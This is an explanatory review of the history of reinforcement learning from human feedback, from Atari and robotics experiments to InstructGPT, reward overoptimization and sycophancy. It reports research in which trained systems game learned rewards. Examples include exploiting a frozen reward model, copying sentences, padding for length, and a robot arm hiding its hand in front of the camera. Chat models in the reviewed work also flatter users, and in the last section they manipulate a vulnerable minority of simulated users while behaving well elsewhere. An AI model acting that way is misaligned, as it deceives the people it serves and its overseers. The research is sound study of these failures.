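Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score fell sharply, because the policy had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly. When judges kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark this behaviour down as it appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation of the reward model.

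*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) presents learned rewards as a general approach to building agents that do what their users intend. By then, researchers could use demonstrations to make an agent competent enough for its behavior to be worth judging, then use comparisons of that behavior to improve it further.

### From video clips to sentences

The original argument for comparisons is much weaker for language. People can show how to summarise an article without having to control an unfamiliar body, and they can write as many demonstrations as a company will pay for. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, nonetheless applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They argued that people express their values in language, so a method for teaching values has to work for language.

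For simple matters of style, such as continuing a story cheerfully, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Judges preferred the result to the original model's text at least 86% of the time. Summaries took 60,000 comparisons and went less well, because the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article. This was not quite what the researchers wanted, but the judges rewarded it. They liked these summaries better than ones written by people, though no better than the article's first three sentences. The instructions told judges to mark down inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some judges apparently treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

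Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their judges and explained why imitation was not enough even when demonstrations were plentiful:

- Cloning treats all departures from the recorded text alike, so a harmless synonym can cost the model as much as an invented fact.
- It trains the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones.
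- It leads to exposure bias, which can make the model's writing worse.

The 2020 paper cites the 2011 DAgger paper for the last point, so the link between robotics and preference training was explicit by then. The 2020 paper also says that imitating human drivers may be much less safe than training a car to drive as people would prefer.

A summarization experiment supported the turn to preferences. Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that was trained on human comparisons over the original human-written summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, but controlling for length reduced their advantage over the human summaries by only about five percentage points. However, the researchers couldn't afford an equal amount of high-quality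 demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether an hour of judging teaches a model more than an hour of careful writing.

### How InstructGPT used both

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. They started with GPT-3, a large model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it in three stages:

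1. The model trained on the contractors' example answers (supervised fine-tuning).
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs, and a reward model trained on the pairs with the formula from 2017.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

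In the third stage, the model maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(text).

The first average covers prompts x and the answers y that the model writes. r is the reward model's score, and π and π_SFT are the probabilities that the current model and the model from stage 1 give to an answer. The second average covers ordinary text from GPT-3's original training. The researchers added this second average because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation from French, and adding it greatly reduced the damage.

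The term with β penalizes the current model for moving away from the demonstration-trained stage 1 model. Suppose the current model gives an answer a probability of one in ten, and the stage 1 model gave it one in a million. The ratio is 100,000, and its logarithm is about 11.5. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon's group had used for summaries, the penalty is 0.58 points. Training therefore favors this answer only if the reward model scores it more than 0.58 points above an answer that both models are equally likely to give. The comparison formula predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 64% of the time at that gap.

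This penalty limits exploitation because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of answers people compared, and most of those came from models trained on demonstrations. An answer that scores well through a flaw in the reward model, for example by repeating a flattering phrase twenty times, is usually one the stage 1 model would almost never write, so it incurs a large penalty. The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Ziegler and colleagues took it from work by Natasha Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue, and calculated it relative to the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, their model wrote nonsense that scored well.

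A small penalty discourages such answers but does not rule them out. If training ran until the objective could rise no further, with β at 0.05, a one-point advantage would multiply an answer's odds against its rival by about 485 million compared with the stage 1 model. So it also matters when developers stop training. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge summaries from models at different points. The summaries got better at first and then worse, until people liked them less the higher the reward model scored them. Stiennon and colleagues note that researchers had seen similar behaviour with learned rewards in robotics.

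*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the penalty using one reward model in place of human judges and a second that learned from it. At a given distance from the starting model, true quality, as scored by the first model, was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits how far training moves the model without making the learned reward model's scores more reliable.

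Demonstrations therefore shaped InstructGPT beyond the first stage. Both the reward model and the final policy started as copies of the demonstration-trained model, and the penalty grew as the policy moved away from that model. The researchers also shifted the reward scale so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average.

The later stages still made a large difference. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the version trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The 73% slightly overstates the advantage of comparisons over demonstrations, because the later stages also increased the total amount of human work.

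### What developers have changed since

The recipe is still standard. Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) describe the usual order in their tutorial as demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective without the γ term, and usually takes the demonstration-trained model as the reference. Most of the changes concern where the reward comes from and how the model learns from it.

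Developers can have a language model make the comparisons instead of human judges, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). The rest of the procedure is much the same. Training still starts from a supervised fine-tuned model and can include a penalty for diverging from it. Other developers use DPO, which needs no reward model.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so people don't have to compare answers. Sun and van der Schaar name GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) as the method developers use for such reasoning tasks. The model writes several answers to one problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and earn one point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answers then count as +1.73 and the wrong ones as −0.58, so training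 makes the right ones more likely. GRPO doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate how well an unfinished answer will score.

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason from such checks without demonstrations. But this model, R1-Zero, mixed languages, and its output was hard to read. For R1, the version meant for users, the company began training with a few thousand demonstrations. These gave the model examples of readable working, which a check on the final answer does not reward.

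### Who brought the idea across

Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF began as a way to train simple simulated robots and Atari players. Christiano and colleagues' citations support this account. They say that they follow the basic approach of Akrour's group and that they ask for comparisons in a way very similar to Wilson's. They also cite Fürnkranz, and Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning. They describe their method as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences. Alignment researchers took learning from comparisons from these earlier groups, although the groups belonged as much to machine learning as to robotics.

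The researchers who brought preference learning from robotics to alignment were mostly not roboticists. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, two of his co-authors at DeepMind, had written doctoral theses on the theory of general reinforcement learning agents.

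Schulman is the clearest link to robot learning. He was not an author of the 2017 paper, but its simulated robots learned with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method he developed with Abbeel, his doctoral supervisor, and others. The summarisers and InstructGPT were trained with its successor, PPO, and Schulman co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. In 2016, he and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Olah and others, when Schulman was at OpenAI and Christiano was at Berkeley, where Russell and Abbeel taught.

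Other roboticists came to alignment through inverse reinforcement learning. Dragan, who co-authored the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, later led AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who had studied under Dragan and Russell, also went to work on safety there. Some contacts do not appear in the citations. For example, Christiano and colleagues thank Pedro Ortega and Owain Evans for reading drafts, and both men worked on what a learner can wrongly infer from a person's actions. Bagnell, who knew the problem of compounding errors well, began publishing on preference training for language models only in 2024, when the method was already standard.

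## What had roboticists learned about human feedback, and was it used?

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge attempts at it, but judging has its own matching problem. Kaiser, Klingspor and Friedrich pointed out in *Human-Agent Interaction and Machine Learning* (1997) that a teacher who gives scores has to know which ones the learner treats as good and bad, or the learner has to know how to translate hers. If a kind teacher marks a robot out of ten and never goes below six, a robot that takes any mark above five as approval will treat all its attempts as good.

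Over the next twenty years, researchers working with robots and simulated agents tested what people mean by the scores they give. They found that people don't use a reward button the way reinforcement learning assumes. Most of these results appeared before the first chat models, so the developers of those models could have used them.

### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. The teachers couldn't tell Sophie what to do. They could only send a score between −1 and +1 by dragging a mouse, or click on an object to attach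 the score to it. Sophie learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each score as feedback on what has just happened.

All but one of the teachers succeeded, but many used the scores for other purposes. On average, 69.8% of their scores were positive. Most people praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of the training, when Sophie was mostly making mistakes. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. They may also have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

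Fifteen of the 18 people gave rewards to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf is not progress on the task, so the researchers interpreted these rewards as meaning "use this next". Sophie's learning program could not interpret rewards that way. People also gave more feedback over time, apparently because they had realized it was helping, although the researchers had expected them to give less as the novelty wore off.

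In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed Sophie so that people could guide her next action as well as score her last one, and she learned significantly better on several measures. Chernova and Thomaz put the gain at up to 50% over feedback alone. Thomaz and Breazeal also found that people used the score less to encourage Sophie once they had a separate encouragement button.

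The bias towards praise does no harm when people compare answers instead of scoring them. A generous judge might score two answers 8 and 9 and a strict one might score them 2 and 3, but both prefer the second. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly for their consistency, but the choice also avoided this problem.

Alignment researchers made less use of guidance. Most preference training still records only which answer a judge picks, so the judge cannot convey that both answers should have asked which country the user lives in. In 2022, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had people write what was wrong with a summary. A model then produced revised summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on the best of them. It reached roughly human level at summarising with only 100 written comments.

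### Adding up the praise

If a trainer scores the learner's last action, the learner can try to predict that score. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method from Knox and Stone (2008), fits a model R̂(s, a) of the score the trainer would give action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest predicted score. It ignores later scores, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered where the action leads. For example, a trainer who praises a chess move presumably does so because of what the move makes possible.

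When Knox and Stone tested human feedback on Tetris, it helped their program learn quickly but did not make it highly skilled. With a person scoring each move, the program cleared about 66 lines in its third game. The strongest programs that learned without a person were still playing at random by then, but one of them cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games.

Reinforcement learning normally adds up later scores instead of ignoring them. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) showed what happens when a learner does this with human feedback. They looked back at 46 people who had trained earlier programs and found that 45 had given more praise than punishment, while the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the 46 had praised Tetris-playing programs that couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

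Now suppose that a trainer gives a robot half a point per step, on average, as it wanders about looking for a goal. With a discount γ of 0.99, walking in circles for ever is worth

0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

If the task ends at the goal, the praise ends too. To make finishing worth as much as circling, the trainer would have to add a final bonus of 50, a hundred times her usual praise. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits problem*, a name they introduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* in 2012.

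Researchers ran tests with 19 models of human scores from an earlier experiment, in which trainers had taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. A program that maximised the undiscounted sum of the predicted scores reached the worst possible result with all 19 models. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, it reached that result with 18. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted learners, and each was stuck repeating a loop.

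In those tests the trainers had finished before the program began adding up their scores, so they couldn't adapt. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train a robot live in a small maze, with γ set at one of five values between 0 and 1. The robot reached the goal less often as γ rose. Many trainers adapted, and most of those with γ at 0.99 or above punished more than they praised. But 35 of the 42 still gave scores that added up to more than zero around at least one loop in the maze.

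The solution was to stop the task from ending. When the robot reached the goal, the program sent it back to the start, where it could go on collecting scores, so finishing no longer meant giving up future ones. With 107 new trainers, the robot then did about equally well at every γ below 1. At high values, some robots also learned something about where the trainer wanted them to go as well as which steps she liked, a benefit that TAMER lacks. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path after training, 9 of 19 successful robots with γ at 0.99 found another way to the goal, while none with γ below 0.9 did. The fix worked less well when the program couldn't recalculate the value of every position in the maze, and in a large task it never could.

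Christiano and colleagues cite this work in their 2017 paper. They also hid the end of each Atari game from the learner, so that it experienced one continuous game. They said they did this because an ending reveals something about the task. Knox and Stone had a different reason for their change, but the effect is the same.

A chat model in ordinary RLHF can't fall into the praise loop, because it receives one score for a complete answer. The loop came back when developers began scoring each step of a written solution. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on such scores could collect high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and could end up worse than a model rewarded only for the right result. They fixed this by limiting the total reward a solution could receive. In 2025, more than ten years after Knox and Stone described the failure, Jie Cheng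 and colleagues proposed valuing a solution by the score of its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its step scores. They reported that summing made training collapse almost at once.

### The same step can earn praise or blame

TAMER assumes that a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action, or at least one that changes slowly. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. They asked people online to train it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing a green area. The trainers scored each step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to +50, for praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. It walked to the goal twice in the same way, and the third time it took a safe but roundabout route. The first step of that third walk was identical for everyone,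 yet the scores differed:

| What the dog had done before | Mean score for the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight through the green area | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the same roundabout route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage*:

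A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then carries on as usual, and V is what it can expect from its usual behaviour. Suppose that crossing the green area is worth 2, the roundabout route 5 and the best route 8. The roundabout route then has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3 for a dog that usually crosses the green area, and 5 − 8 = −3 for a dog that usually takes the best route. People's scores didn't match the advantage perfectly. A dog that always takes the roundabout route should get a score of zero for it, but people gave that dog the lowest scores of all.

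COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's score directly, without modelling what the trainer likes. It makes a praised action more likely and a punished one less likely, in proportion to the score. When a good action becomes routine and the trainer stops praising it, COACH leaves the policy unchanged, whereas TAMER, which treats the score for an action as fixed, can unlearn the action. A small wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds and people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH applied each score to an earlier action. The right delay depends on the task, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used one of just over a second.

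In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn badly whether people score improvement, the action itself or the immediate reward. They proved that a modified version handles all three kinds of feedback.

A learner's skill also affects when people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. For half of them, the robot would succeed in 75% of attempts if left alone, and for the rest, 25%. People missed 11.3% of the worse robot's failures and only 2.8% of the better one's. They also interrupted 9.8% of the attempts that the better robot was about to complete, against 2.0% for the worse one. The researchers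 had expected people to trust the better robot and overlook its mistakes. People seem to hold a capable robot to a higher standard, so a learner that treats silence as approval would pick up more mistakes early in training.

Side-by-side comparisons remove much of this problem, because the judge sees both answers and her expectations affect them equally. The problem returns when a company learns from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its product, since users judge each answer against what they have come to expect. In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed KTO, a training method for such data. It measures each answer against a reference point that changes with the model, much as COACH's scores do. They took the idea from Kahneman and Tversky's psychology of gains and losses, so they reached the same insight in a different way. In models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched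 or beat methods that use pairs of answers.

### What does a comparison measure?

The formula behind reward models assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox re-examined this assumption with Stone, Scott Niekum and others in a 2022 paper, "Models of human preference for learning reward functions". Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a door and loses one point for every step it takes. A judge sees two clips of three steps each, one in which the robot walks towards the door and one in which it walks away. Both clips total −3, so the formula predicts that she is equally likely to choose either, although anyone who knows where the door is would choose the first.

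Knox and colleagues therefore proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V\*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the best total still available from a situation. Walking towards the door has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 6, three points for the wasted steps and three for the walk back. If regret takes the place of total reward in the formula, the judge chooses the first clip 99.8% of the time. This carries TAMER's view of feedback, as a judgement that already takes the future into account, over to comparisons. In a simulated delivery task, regret predicted people's real choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour.

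A 2023 follow-up, which Dragan co-wrote, gave a partly reassuring explanation of why RLHF works even if its formula is wrong. If people judge by regret, a reward model trained in the usual way learns roughly how good each action is in the long run. Treating that as a reward does little harm, with one exception. If the scores for the best actions come out slightly above zero, a learner that adds them up can raise its total by never finishing, much as in the praise loop.

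For a chat model that answers a single question, the two views are equivalent. Both answers start from the same prompt, so V\*(start) is the same for both, and no further reward is available after either one ends. The difference in regret therefore equals the difference in reward, so developers who ignored the regret model were no worse off in this case.

Michael Zhang, Knox and Eunsol Choi argued in 2024 that, in a longer conversation, judges who see only the next reply will tend to favour one that guesses what the user meant over one that asks. They therefore labelled each reply by simulating the turn that would follow it. Models trained on these labels learned to ask clarifying questions and scored 5% higher at matching the answers that different users had wanted. Knox clearly brought this lesson from work on robots and simulated agents, but only after the standard recipe had spread.

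Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Dragan had meanwhile looked for one formula to cover every kind of feedback. "Reward-rational (implicit) choice" (2020) treats each signal as a choice among options, each of which stands for some behaviour. It uses the Boltzmann model, in which the person is more likely to choose better options. When she compares two clips, the options are the clips. When she gives a demonstration, they are all the movements she could have made. When she pushes the robot's arm aside, she chooses the corrected movement over the one the robot was about to make.

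Praise and blame also fit the framework. Praise stands for what the robot did, and blame for what the person had expected it to do. If the robot's behaviour is worth 2 and she expected 1, she praises it 73% of the time (with β at 1). If she expected 3, that falls to 27%, as with the virtual dog. The framework lets a robot combine all these signals into a single estimate of the reward. The robot can also learn from which kind of feedback she chooses, since someone who reaches for the off switch is probably more worried than someone who nudges the arm.

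Developers usually train chat models on demonstrations and comparisons in separate stages instead of combining the two in a joint estimate. Nobody seems to have measured what a large chat model would gain from a joint estimate, so it is unclear whether keeping the stages separate does any harm.

### Reward models that learn the wrong cause

A driving policy trained by cloning can learn to brake in response to the brake light, and a reward model can similarly learn to reward things that merely correlate with what people like. Jeremy Tien and colleagues, including Dragan and Daniel Brown, who had worked on T-REX, studied this problem in 2022 with simulated tasks such as feeding a person or scratching an itch. Their reward models predicted held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but policies trained on them often did badly. The policies reached situations the comparisons had not covered, where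 the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. Irrelevant features in the data, errors in the comparisons and information missing from the model's inputs all made this worse.

In language models, length is often a misleading cue, like the brake light. To test how much it mattered, Prasann Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model in 2023 with a rule that rewarded only length. The rule reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning in their three settings. The judges in those tests evidently favored longer responses too, so it is hard to tell how much the reward model was at fault.

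One remedy resembles de Haan and colleagues' experiments on their cloned drivers. Pragya Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that only one thing changed. They trained the reward model to prefer the better version when the change affected quality, such as by introducing a factual error, and to score both versions equally when it affected only style. This raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%. The method depends on the rewriting model correctly identifying which differences should matter.

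### Does averaging over many raters help?

There is a good case that chat models don't need much of this research. Sophie had one teacher, who reacted in real time to single actions, whereas a reward model learns from dozens or hundreds of raters, who read finished answers at their own pace. Their reaction times don't matter, and one rater's habit of encouraging a struggling learner has little effect on the combined ratings.

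Averaging out differences between raters works only if those differences are noise. Michael Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied two large sets of comparisons and found that most disagreements between raters had understandable causes, such as a vague request or different tastes in style. A standard reward model doesn't distinguish an answer that everyone mildly prefers from one that divides people.

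Suppose that 55% of raters find a joke in an answer slightly amusing (+1) and 45% find it offensive (−5). On average the joke is worth −1.7. But the answer with the joke wins 55% of comparisons against a plain answer worth 0, so the reward model scores it higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, which is the information Kaiser and colleagues wanted a learner to translate. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this effect in 2023 and proposed reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range is a sign that people disagree, and using that sign made a model harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

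Averaging can't remove a weakness that most raters share, just as it can't remove a mistake that a teacher makes every time. OpenAI reported an example from the 2017 experiments, in which a simulated robot trained from comparisons to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Every judge who watched through that camera would have made the same mistake.

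With chat models, the shared weakness is often a preference for agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. The resulting habit of telling people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF can also make errors harder to spot. People given a few minutes per question accepted a model's wrong answers more often after it was trained with RLHF, by about 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming, although the model had not improved at either task.

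Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benade and Ariel Procaccia analysed how this happens in "How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy" (2026). Suppose that raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that doesn't 55% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement 0.2 points higher. If the model starts out agreeing half the time and training runs to its optimum with a penalty strength β of 0.05, the odds of agreement are multiplied by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, and the model ends up agreeing 98% of the time. In practice developers stop training earlier. Hiring more raters wouldn't correct the preference, because it would only measure the 55% more exactly.

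OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of release because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

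Myra Cheng and colleagues have since measured how people respond to flattery from AI models, in a study that first appeared in 2025 and then in *Science* in 2026. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated that advice as better and trusted the model more, so a company that trains on such ratings will reward harmful flattery.

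Pooling feedback from many people may not protect the few who are easiest to mislead. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, again including Dragan, trained chat models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all conversations would have looked fine. Using another language model to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data helped in some tests, but in others the manipulation became subtler.
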